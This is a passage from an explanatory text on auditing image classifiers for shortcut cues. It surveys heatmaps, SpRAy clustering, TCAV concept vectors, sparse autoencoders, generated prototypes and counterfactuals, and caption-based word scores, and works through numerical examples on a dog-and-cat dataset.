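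A heatmap can look reassuring even when the network relies on a shortcut. Google PAIR gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs by their colour. Its heatmaps highlight the animal's face and body, which is what one would hope to see from a network that recognised the animal by its shape.

A heatmap has no particular region to highlight when a cue covers the whole image. In the Camelyon17 tissue samples, one hospital's images are pinker and the other's more purple, and the tint covers the cancer cells too. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME can't explain this label, because greying out any one patch leaves the rest of the picture sepia.

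Heatmaps are also poor at marking something that is missing. The green rule labels a dog on a sofa "cat" because there is no green, but a heatmap has no particular place to mark that absence. Google PAIR tested this with a network whose training data had a watermark on half of the cat pictures. It measured the share of the heatmap's brightest 0.5 percent of pixels that fell inside the watermark's rectangle. Most of these pixels were in the rectangle when the network mistook a watermarked dog for a cat, but very few maps highlighted the area where it would have been when the network mistook an unmarked cat for a dog. According to a footnote, some of those cats may have been misclassified because of poor training rather than the missing watermark.

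Some methods, such as LRP, can give a region a negative value, which means that the region counted against the answer. This helps when two cues conflict. Delzer and Bender show a face from their dataset of smiles and watermarks in which the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the bold watermark counted against that answer.

### The copyright tag on the horses

When a shortcut cue is small and always appears in a similar place, a few heatmaps may be enough to find it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches. Both performed very well on horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs.

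The LRP heatmaps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector model mostly highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. Researchers had used the dataset for almost ten years without noticing this.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested what the heatmaps suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, but the researchers needed the heatmaps to know which edits to try.

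Finding the tag also depended on which pictures someone checked. One fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so a person checking ten at random would have had about an 11 percent chance of missing it. For a cue that occurs in 2 percent of a class, that chance would be 82 percent.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is the same researchers' method for checking a whole dataset. It groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each group. The steps are:

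1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Build a similarity graph, which links each heatmap to others like it. One common measure of similarity is s<sub>ij</sub> = exp(−‖h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones. Links between heatmaps that are not near neighbours can be set to 0.
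4. Compute the graph's Laplacian, L = I − D<sup>−1</sup>S. S is the table of similarities, D holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others, and I is the identity matrix.
5. Find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. (L multiplied by an eigenvector gives the same vector times a number, the eigenvalue.) Each heatmap has one entry in every eigenvector, and these entries serve as its coordinates. This is the embedding, in which strongly linked heatmaps lie close together.
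6. Divide the embedding into clusters. A large jump between one eigenvalue and the next suggests how many there are.
7. Have a person look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster and work out what the model is using.

For example, four photographs of dogs can be clustered by the share of each heatmap's heat that falls on the lawn and the share that falls on the dog. These shares are 0.8 and 0.2 in the first two photographs, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other two. With σ = 0.35, the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.02 between photographs from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.07, 1.96 and 1.96, and the jump after the second one means there are two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.07 is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its signs separate the lawn pair from the dog pair.

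On the horse pictures, SpRAy found four clusters for the Fisher vector model: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. The tags probably form two clusters because their position in the heatmap depends on the picture's shape. A cue that can appear anywhere, like a ball on a lawn, could be scattered over many clusters.

The heatmaps had already revealed the tag before this analysis. SpRAy revealed a different shortcut in the neural network, which did not use the tag. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Annotating the original photographs wouldn't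 have revealed it either, because the padding was added later.

### How SpRAy fared in 2026

Most correction methods require knowing which images contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender tried to identify those images with SpRAy. They used a variant of LRP that can follow relevance through selected channels, which are the outputs of individual filters, and took the heatmaps from layers inside the network. In principle, this avoids the problem with colour casts, because different channels may respond to tint and cell shape even though both cover the same pixels.

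In the datasets with the proportions of our thousand photographs, each minority group really contains ten images. Their percentages work out to these counts:

| Dataset | Cue | Minority group in the first class | Minority group in the second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | background brightness | 10 found, all correct | 11 found, 9 correct |
| Smiling | opacity of a watermark | 30 found, 6 correct | 12 found, 7 correct |
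| Camelyon17 | colour cast | no usable result | 11 found, 8 correct |
| Blond | gender | no usable result | no usable result |

They also tested versions of these four datasets in which the cue was rare in one class and evenly split in the other, and the follicle images in their natural proportions. SpRAy gave usable labels for both classes in five of the nine datasets. For the follicle images, 76 percent of those it assigned to one minority group belonged there, as did 63 percent of those it assigned to the other.

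Even these results took a lot of work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, although DBSCAN occasionally did, so the researchers plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. The choice of layer mattered most. For Squares, a middle layer separated bright from dark backgrounds better than a late one, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. Clearer heatmaps did not reliably give better clusters, since clear maps of faces sometimes gave useless clusters and poor maps of squares gave excellent ones.

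Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, so they could tell when a setting had worked. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have arrived at the same clusters. In Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out a black bar across a few images instead of the colour cast. In Blond, it often grouped the faces by background colour. Either could be a real, unplanned shortcut, but there were no labels to check this.

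Identifying exactly which ten images are exceptions is harder than discovering that a network uses grass. If most of the 490 heatmaps for dogs on grass highlight the grass, a developer can see that without correctly sorting any of the indoor dogs. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using SpRAy to label groups than against using it to look for possible shortcuts. But the black bar and the face backgrounds show that the most visible cluster may not reflect the most important cue.

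### Comparing the heatmaps of three networks

A person still has to interpret each SpRAy cluster. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, published in August, replace part of this judgement with a comparison. For each image they compute heatmaps from three networks:

- the network under audit
- a reference network, trained for the same task on data with roughly equal groups
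- an attribute network, trained on the same balanced data to recognise the suspected cue, such as grass

They divide each heatmap into a grid and rank the cells by how much heat they contain. Call the three lists of ranks u for the audited network, w for the reference and v for the attribute network. A linear regression removes from u and v whatever w can explain, and the shortcut score is the correlation between what remains. This is a partial correlation, which can also be written with the ordinary correlations r between the lists:

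shortcut score = (r<sub>uv</sub> − r<sub>uw</sub> × r<sub>vw</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>uw</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>vw</sub>²))

Suppose the audited network's ranks correlate at 0.6 with the grass network's and at 0.5 with the reference's, and the grass network's ranks correlate at 0.3 with the reference's. The shortcut score is then (0.6 − 0.15) / √(0.75 × 0.91), or 0.54. Swapping v and w gives a task score of 0.42, which measures how closely the audited network's ranks match the reference's after controlling for the grass network.

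Both scores are sums over the grid cells, so each can be turned back into a map of the cells that raised it. The researchers then look for patterns that recur in these maps across many images. In their main analysis they describe every image as a mixture of eight such patterns, which they call shortcut groups. (These are not groups in the sense of cats on grass, since they depend on where the heat falls.)

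To test whether the patterns help an auditor, the researchers measured the network's error rate for each pattern in one half of a test set. They then used these rates to pick the 20 percent of images in the other half that the network seemed most likely to get wrong. A random 20 percent of images would contain, on average, 20 percent of the errors.

| Dataset | Task | Suspected cue | Errors found, vision transformer | Errors found, ResNet-50 |
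|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird or waterbird | background | 48.1% | 73.8% |
| CheXpert | fluid around the lungs | patient's sex | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Camelyon17 | tumour tissue | medical centre | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| ISIC2019 | melanoma | source of the image | 40.2% | 31.5% |

The Waterbirds training set was ten times the size of our dataset but had the same proportions, with 4,900 pictures in each majority group and 100 in each minority group. Its task maps concentrated on the centre of the picture, where the birds usually are, and its shortcut maps spread over the background. In the chest X-rays from CheXpert, the shortcut maps marked the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, which makes sense for a network that responds to the patient's sex. In Camelyon17, both kinds of map were mostly diffuse, as expected if the cue is a tint.

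The shortcut score contributed little to finding errors, though. Used alone, it found 17 to 37 percent of them, and on Camelyon17 and ISIC2019 it did no better than chance. A low task score found more errors than the eight patterns did in nine of ten comparisons, which included a fifth dataset, of faces. So an image is more likely to be misclassified if the audited network differs from the reference than if it agrees with the attribute network.

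Achara and colleagues also covered the eighth of each image where the shortcut pattern was strongest. If the network depended on those cells, the gap between its best and worst groups should have shrunk. It shrank by 6 to 7 percentage points on the chest X-rays but grew by 1 to 2 on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result may reflect the same problem as the two half-lawns, because covering an eighth of a picture leaves most of a lake or forest visible. The maps also highlight cells that both networks rank lower than expected, and the researchers warn against treating the maps as proof of what causes a prediction.

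The main limitation is that the auditor has to name each suspected attribute in advance and label images for it, one attribute at a time. The balanced training set for Waterbirds had 2,500 images in each group, while our dataset has ten images of dogs indoors. A developer who could collect 2,500 images per group would probably do better to deploy the reference network. The method makes more sense for an auditor who has to assess a finished model and wants to know where in the image it goes wrong.

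### Grouping images by their errors

Other methods skip heatmaps and look for slices, which are sets of similar images that the model often misclassifies. Domino (2022) represents the images with an encoder trained on both pictures and text, then looks for clusters with unusually many errors. Others divide up the model's own internal representation or search metadata.

Error grouping doesn't require the auditor to suspect an attribute beforehand, and it can work when the cue is a colour cast or something missing from the picture. If the green rule classified 250 new photographs from each group, its 500 errors would form two obvious slices, dogs indoors and cats on grass. An auditor could see what the pictures in each slice have in common without knowing how the model works internally.

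But grouping errors only works if there are enough of them. On a random 200 of the thousand photographs, the green rule makes about four errors. A network that has memorised the exceptions makes none on its training pictures, and if every dog were on grass and every cat indoors, there would be no errors in the test set either. SpRAy can still work in these cases because it compares how the network reached its answers, including the correct ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues stress this advantage over methods that compare only predictions.

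An error slice may also have nothing to do with a shortcut, since blurred photographs and dogs seen from behind are hard to classify anyway. Achara and colleagues point out that a slice identifies the images at risk but not the cue behind the errors or where that cue appears in the image. They suggest first using error slices to find candidate attributes, then applying their own heatmap comparison to each candidate.

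## Naming the cue: concept tests, internal features, generated images and descriptions

A heatmap or an error slice may show that something in the background affects the classifier's answer, but a warning has to say what it is. "Check animals on green backgrounds" and "check animals photographed outdoors" would lead a user to check different pictures. A developer can look for the right description by testing a concept they already have in mind, labeling the features inside the network, generating images that show what the network responds to, or comparing descriptions of the pictures it gets right and wrong.

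### Testing a concept with TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test for "green background", the developer collects pictures with and without green backgrounds, runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the green-background side.

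The next step measures how the "dog" score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. This is the directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations of picture x, and h is the part of the network that turns them into the "dog" score. The TCAV score is the share of dog pictures for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV score = number of dog pictures with S(x) > 0 / number of dog pictures

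Suppose the layer has only two units and v is (0.8, 0.6). For one photograph, the "dog" score rises by 0.5 for each point of activation in the first unit and by 0.2 for each point in the second, so the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). The derivative along v is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, so more green would raise the score. For another photograph, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1) and the derivative is −0.18. If the derivative is positive for 450 of the 500 dog photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. A concept that makes no difference should score about 0.5.

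Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. For zebras, this test removed a vector for "dotted" that had scored high in one layer, and "striped" remained the most important pattern.

In two widely used ImageNet networks, TCAV linked "red" to fire engines and "female" to aprons. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered for "dumbbell". The researchers also wrote captions on pictures of cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the captions were correct, and used accuracy on uncaptioned pictures to estimate which cue each network relied on. TCAV scores closely matched these estimates, while people who looked at heatmaps from the same networks identified the cue little better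 than by guessing.

The TCAV score counts only the sign of each derivative. If extra green raised the "dog" score by a tiny amount for every dog, the TCAV score would be 1, the same as for the green rule, so the average size of the derivatives is worth reporting too. The derivatives also measure only the effect of slightly more green, which may be zero in a photograph that is already mostly lawn. The plain gradient failed on the two half-lawns for the same reason. The developer should therefore also run the test on dogs photographed indoors.

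To distinguish green from grass, the developer can use what Kim and colleagues call a relative concept vector, which separates pictures of two related concepts instead of separating pictures of one concept from random pictures. One set would contain lawns and the other the same lawns recoloured brown. Because the texture and layout are the same in both sets, the vector should represent colour.

### When the vector for green also points towards dogs

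A developer might get the concept pictures by splitting the thousand photographs into the 500 on grass and the other 500. Most of the grass pictures show dogs, so the vector can encode "dog" as well as "green".

Suppose one unit has an activation of 4 for a green background and 0 otherwise, and another has 3 for a dog and 0 for a cat. Taking the difference between the average activations of the two sets is a simple way to get a concept vector:

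average with grass = (4, 0.98 × 3) = (4, 2.94)

average without grass = (0, 0.02 × 3) = (0, 0.06)

difference = (4, 2.88), or (0.81, 0.58) when scaled to length 1

Another network ignores the background, and its "dog" score is twice the dog unit's value. Its gradient is (0, 2), so the derivative is about 1.2 for every dog and the TCAV score for green is 1, even though the network uses only the dog unit. A vector for "dog", calculated in the same way, would be (0.79, 0.62), almost the same direction as the vector for green.

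A linear classifier would avoid this error if the activations contained no noise, because the green unit alone would separate the two sets. With noise, the dog unit also helps the classifier predict the background. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects both units, the least-squares classifier gives the direction (0.85, 0.52), which is hardly better.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a different kind of vector to solve a related problem. They show that linear classifiers also give weight to distractors, which are signals unrelated to the concept. Suppose unit A responds to green and to brightness, and unit B only to brightness. Subtracting B from A cancels the brightness and leaves the green, so a good classifier for green learns the direction (0.71, −0.71). But adding green to a picture changes only unit A. If the "dog" score is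 A + 2 × B, adding green raises the score, but the derivative along the classifier's vector is 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71, so the test would wrongly indicate that green lowers it.

The pattern-based vector reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the concept from the activations, it predicts the activations from the concept label t:

v = cov(activations, t) / var(t)

For a yes-or-no label, this points in the same direction as the difference between the two averages. If the two sets in the brightness example are equally bright on average, it is (1, 0), which is the correct direction.

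To test this, Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in images, such as a timestamp in skin-lesion images and extra brightness in X-rays of hands. They found the true direction by comparing each picture's activations with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets, the pattern-based vector was closer to that direction than the linear classifier's vector was. The classifier's vector was better for detecting whether a picture contained the concept. On artificial birds whose species depended on a single body part, the pattern-based vectors led to the correct TCAV result for all three networks tested, while the linear classifiers' vectors led to a fully correct result for only one.

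This does not help with confounded pictures, because taking the difference between averages mixed green with dog in the example. Delzer and Bender therefore advise computing the vector from pictures of a single class. With dogs only, the averages are (4, 3) and (0, 3), and their difference, (4, 0), has no dog component. But our dataset has only ten indoor dogs, and anything else they have in common would enter the vector.

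A safer option is to use the researchers' check to compute the vector. The developer recolours the lawns in, say, 100 dog photographs and averages the changes in activation. Each dog is the same in both versions, so it can't contribute to the vector.

Another approach separates concepts after training the vectors. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that concepts that often occur together in photographs of celebrities, such as "beard" and "necktie", had similar vectors, even with the pattern-based method. They train several vectors together and add a penalty:

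total loss = loss of the pattern-based vectors + α × ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

C contains one vector per row, and I is the identity matrix, so the penalty is smallest when all the vectors are at right angles. After 300 passes through the data, the vectors were nearly at right angles and still separated pictures with and without each concept about as well as before. However, a network may store two concepts in overlapping directions, and forcing those apart gives the wrong answer. Linked features in the researchers' artificial dataset also occurred together only 70 percent of the time, while in our dataset the vectors for "green" and "dog" start out almost identical.

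The developer can check any of these vectors by sorting new pictures by how closely their activations match it. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes this way using a vector for "CEO", and the best matches were pinstripes. With a vector for "green", dogs on sofas should rank no higher than cats on sofas.

### Labelling the features inside a network

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of. The alternative is to start with the features the network has learned and have people name them.

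Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to images, because the units of such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. Its second-to-last layer has 2,048 units. For each class, the researchers ranked the units by

importance = average activation on pictures assigned to the class × weight of the unit in the class score

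and kept the top five. Five crowd workers then judged each unit from the five pictures that activated it most and their heatmaps, much as in the later spuriosity rankings of Moayeri and colleagues. The workers also saw versions of the pictures altered to activate the unit even more. These altered versions help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the alteration strengthened the wires.

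The researchers counted a unit as spurious if most workers answered that it responded to the background or a separate object. They counted 160 of the 1,160 units in 232 classes as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious unit. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

To check whether five pictures were enough to judge a unit, Singla and Feizi ranked, for each spurious unit, the 65 pictures of the class that activated it most, and showed workers the top five and bottom five. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers agreed that both sets highlighted the same thing.

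A unit's name describes what activates it in the robust network, but another network may not use the same cue. The researchers tested a standard ResNet-50 by adding noise to the regions the heatmaps marked. For "drake", a male duck, noise on a spurious region such as water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, but noise on a part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. Across classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the object.

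Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues that have no specific location in the image, such as gender. A colour cast would be hard to detect for the same reason.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for combinations of units instead of single ones. They multiplied each unit's activation by its weight for the class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most among the class's training pictures. The class score is then a sum of one contribution per component:

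class score = α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + … + constant

One component for "hummingbird" responded to red bird feeders, which are visible in about 15 percent of the training pictures. None of the five most important single units in an earlier robust network responded to the feeders, because several of those units responded to similar pictures.

For each component, the researchers also altered a plain grey image to raise that component's contribution. If the result showed a feeder but no bird, and the network still labelled it "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder alone was probably enough to produce that label. A person spent about 45 seconds per class looking at ten components, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

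A search for variation can miss a cue that appears in almost every image of a class, such as grass in our dog photographs. Grass is present in 98 percent of them, so its variance is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, compared with 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, for a cue present in 15 percent of a class. Grass would add a lot to the average "dog" score but little to the variation around it, so Singla and Feizi's ranking, which uses averages, seems more likely to find it.

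### Confirming reliance with pictures of the cue alone

Neuhaus and colleagues tested each named cue on real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They searched nine million pictures for those that strongly activated a component, and built Spurious ImageNet from 75 pictures for each of 100 cues. Networks predicted "freight car" from graffiti and "koala" from eucalyptus leaves. They even predicted "hummingbird" for pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is an available label.

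They measured reliance as the chance that the classifier gives a class a higher probability on a random test picture of that class than on a random picture of the cue alone. They call this a spurious score too, but here 1 means no reliance.

| Network | Training | Average over 100 cues |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
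| ConvNeXt-L | captioned web images, then ImageNet | 0.879 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection that has separate labels for some of the cues, such as bird feeders, so a network trained on it can learn to distinguish the feeder from the bird. These models are now old. The pictures are harder than average because the researchers kept only those that at least two of four chosen classifiers got wrong. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four, which may make it look worse in comparison.

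A dog-and-cat developer could do the same with 75 photographs of empty lawns. The green rule gives every lawn the same probability of "dog" as it gives a dog on grass, and a higher one than it gives a dog indoors. If ties count as half, the rule scores 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.49. A network that gives a high probability of "dog" only when the image contains an animal would score close to 1.

### Sparse autoencoders

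A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

activations ≈ b + a<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + …

Training it requires pictures but no labels. Training adjusts the directions v so that the sum comes close to the original activations while most of the strengths a are zero for any one picture. Ideally, each direction then stands for one thing, such as grass. *SALVE* (2025) applied the technique to a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer and found features specific to single classes in both, including one for churches and one for English springer spaniels.

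Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained autoencoders with 30,000 directions on the final layer of several CLIP encoders, allowing 64 to be active per picture. To name a direction, they averaged the encodings of the pictures that activated it most and chose the closest match from a list of words. They then estimated how much each direction contributed to a prediction y:

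relevance = a × ∂y/∂a

Suppose the grass direction has a strength of 2.0 in one photograph, and the "dog" score rises by 0.15 for each unit of strength. The direction's relevance is then 2.0 × 0.15 = 0.30. Dreyer and colleagues flag a direction if its relevance is high but it matches none of the expected words, or if its relevance is more than three standard deviations above its average on reference pictures.

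With our photographs, whether either rule worked would depend on the choice of reference pictures and words. If the reference pictures are the training photographs of dogs, grass has a high relevance in nearly all of them, so its high relevance in another photograph of a dog on a lawn would not be unusual. The other rule would flag grass only if the list of expected words included animals but not backgrounds.

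The researchers found hundreds of unexpected directions in CLIP, including some linked to words with several meanings and to writing in the pictures. In a case study on skin lesions, a classifier trained on CLIP's encodings relied on background features. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues automated the identification of spurious autoencoder features for chest X-rays.

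The accuracy of an automatic name depends on the images used to generate it. If the images that most strongly activate a direction all show dogs on sunny lawns, "dog", "lawn" and "sunny day" fit equally well. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that looking at the most activating images works for features with a clear location but may fail for others. If a name is in doubt, the developer could recolour the lawns, run the edited images through the network and check whether the direction's activation falls.

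### Drawing what the network takes for a dog

Generated images can reveal a cue without any dataset. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, start with random pixels and first adjust them until the network considers all classes about equally likely. They then change the pixels over 512 steps to lower

loss = −(score of the chosen class) + penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels

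Randomly shifting, rotating and resizing the image during the process discourages patterns that work only in one exact position. The resulting image, called a prototype, shows what the network responds to most strongly for that class. For the green rule, the prototype of a dog would be a green rectangle.

Without such constraints, the process tends to produce high-scoring noise with no recognizable content. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore compared the prototypes' activations with the average activations of real pictures from the same class. In ResNet-18, the average rank correlation was 0.54 for prototypes, 0.50 for individual real pictures of the class and 0.41 for pictures of other classes. By this measure, the network processes a prototype much like a typical photograph of the class.

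The researchers used two prototypes to predict errors. The prototype for "academic gown" contained a light-skinned face, and the network recognised gowns on 72.5 percent of lighter-skinned people and 60 percent of darker-skinned people. With about 50 pictures in each set, that gap could well be chance. The face was much weaker in the prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap. Accuracy on mortarboards fell from 92.3 percent in pictures without a face to 70.5 percent in pictures with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

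One prototype may not show every cue, since if a network accepts either a lawn or a dog's face, the prototype needs only one of them to score highly. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that other researchers have built networks that produce misleading visualisations without changing their decisions. An accidental shortcut is unlikely to be concealed this way, but an auditor who doesn't trust the model's supplier can't rule out deliberate concealment.

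### Finding the smallest change from dog to cat

A prototype represents a whole class. A counterfactual image starts from one photograph and changes it as little as possible until the network gives a different answer:

minimise distance(x, x′) + λ × loss(network's output for x′, "cat")

Here x is the original photograph, x′ is the altered one, and λ sets how strongly the process pushes for the new answer.

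The two-number model from the discussion of simplicity bias shows why this reveals a cue. Partway through training, its weight for green was 0.35 and its weight for shape was 0.06, so a dog on a lawn scored 0.35 × 10 + 0.06 × 1 = 3.56. Lowering green by 10.2, about half the difference between a lawn and a living room, would bring the score to zero. Changing shape alone would take 59 points, but a complete change from dog to cat is only 2. If distance is the sum of the changes, the closest counterfactual removes the green and leaves the dog unchanged.

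The smallest change to a real photograph that changes a network's prediction is usually noise that nobody can see, as in the adversarial examples that attackers use to fool networks. Neuhaus and colleagues give this as the reason counterfactual images are difficult to make. Robust networks are less prone to the problem. For ordinary networks, researchers use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step.

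In one common approach, the developer adds noise to the dog photograph and lets the diffusion model remove it. At each step, the classifier's gradient steers the picture towards "cat", while the distance term keeps it close to the original. If the lawn turns brown and the dog stays the same, the classifier probably relies on green. The animal matters more to the classifier if its muzzle and ears change instead of the lawn.

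But the diffusion model may have learned from web pictures in which cats are mostly indoors. When it turns a dog into a cat, it may then also replace the lawn with a carpet, even if the classifier ignores lawns. To check, the developer can copy only the changed background into the original photograph and run the classifier again. If the classifier still answers "dog", the background alone did not change its answer to "cat".

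Reviewing hundreds of image pairs takes time, and people may disagree about what changed. Counterfactual alignment, a method from 2023, measures the change with a second classifier. The developer makes counterfactual images for the dog classifier and runs a grass classifier on them. Suppose that across 200 photographs the average probability of "dog" falls from 0.97 to 0.30, the average probability of "grass" falls from 0.95 to 0.15, and the two falls are correlated across photographs. The changes that affect the dog classifier then also remove grass. As a control, the developer can make equally large changes that leave the "dog" output unchanged and check that the grass output stays high.

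The grass classifier needs training pictures in which grass and dogs appear independently of each other, since otherwise it might use the dog to recognise grass, as in the G-AUDIT example.

These images can also serve as training data for a corrected model. For diagnosis, a few dozen are usually enough to suggest a name.

### Scoring words in captions

The last approach uses ordinary photographs and their descriptions. A vision-language model captions every test picture, and the developer compares the classifier's accuracy on pictures whose caption contains a word with its accuracy on the rest:

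word score = accuracy with the word − accuracy without it

For "grass" and the green rule, the result depends on how the developer groups the thousand photographs:

| Photographs | Accuracy with "grass" | Accuracy without "grass" | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Cats | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Both together | 98% | 98% | 0 |

The score does not reveal the shortcut when calculated over all the photographs, because grass helps with dogs exactly as much as it hurts with cats. The developer has to calculate it separately for each class. Opposite signs in the two classes, as here, strongly suggest that the word names a cue for one of them.

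Caption errors matter more here than they did for counting tags. The captioner from the earlier example mentions grass in 80 percent of the pictures that contain it and in 10 percent of those that don't. Among the 500 dogs, 107 have captions without the word "grass", but 98 of those dogs are on grass. The green rule classifies these 98 correctly, so its accuracy on the 107 is 92 percent and the word score falls from 100 points to 8. On a test set with 250 dogs on grass and 250 indoors, the same captioner would give a score of 71 points. Photographs from varied sources therefore help even before the developer knows which cue to vary.

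Many other words will score high because the things they name often appear with grass. Suppose that 50 of the 250 dogs on grass have a frisbee and none of the indoor dogs do. The green rule gets all 50 right, compared with 200 of the other 450 dogs (44%), so "frisbee" scores 56 points. To see which word matters, the developer can take only the dogs on grass and compare those with a frisbee to those without. The green rule gets all of them right, so the score for "frisbee" drops to zero.

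Even then, the result would be "grass", because people and captioning models describe a lawn that way and rarely mention a "green background". A developer who stops here will have named something that only accompanies the real cue, just as the classifier relied on something that only accompanies the object it was meant to recognize.

Language models can automate more of the search. The developer can give one the captions of correctly and incorrectly classified dogs and ask it to propose phrases, such as "animal on furniture", for cues that no single word captures. A vision-language model then checks whether each phrase fits each picture, and the developer tests the phrase with the word score. The developer should use separate pictures for proposing and testing, because with hundreds of phrases, some will fit the errors by chance.

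*SpurLens* (2025) automates the detection of spurious cues in multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, and compares their accuracy on pictures with and without a cue. In one experiment, simple classifiers trained on the image encoder of the model Qwen2-VL had about the same average accuracy gap as the whole model. The encoder therefore seems to cause much of the problem, although the gaps for individual classes matched only loosely (rank correlation 0.48). The models that write the captions could have the same weakness. If one of them fails to recognise dogs without a lawn, its descriptions will be worst for the pictures that would expose the shortcut.

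### Choosing between the four

| Approach | What the developer must have beforehand | Main cost | How it can name the wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept test | A concept to test and example pictures | About 30 pictures per concept, more if they need editing | The example pictures differ in something else, such as the animal |
| Internal features | A layer to inspect and pictures that activate its features | 45 seconds of a person's time per class for Neuhaus and colleagues, plus training for an autoencoder | People name what the top pictures have in common, which may not be what activates the feature |
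| Generated images | No suspected cue, but for counterfactuals a suitable image generator | Hundreds of steps per image, and time to look at the results | The generator adds its own associations, or shows one cue of several |
| Descriptions | Labelled test pictures that include some exceptions | One caption per picture | The captions mention something that accompanies the cue, or omit it |

Concept tests suit a developer who already has a short list of suspected cues. Internal features, generated images and descriptions can suggest cues that nobody has thought of, which the developer can then test with a concept vector or an edited picture. An auditor who can only send pictures to a finished model has fewer options, because TCAV and internal features require access to the activations, and the usual ways of generating images require gradients. The auditor can still use captions, or photographs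 that show only the suspected cue, such as empty lawns, because both need only the model's predictions.

The approaches can agree and still name the wrong cue. Top pictures, captions and a concept vector learned from ordinary lawns could all point to "grass", since all three depend on photographs of green grass. In the earlier editing test, however, the network relied mainly on the colour. A user warned about grass would know to doubt the answer for a cat in the garden, but would have no reason to doubt it for a cat on a green carpet.

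## How well explanations expose a shortcut that nobody suspected

A heatmap or a list of concepts exposes a shortcut only if the person looking at it notices that something is wrong. Researchers who demonstrate these methods often know the shortcut already, because they planted it. Whether other people notice it depends on what they know beforehand and which images they see.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

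In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, ran an early experiment with encouraging results. They deliberately built a faulty classifier by training a simple linear model on features from a pretrained network, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model labeled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

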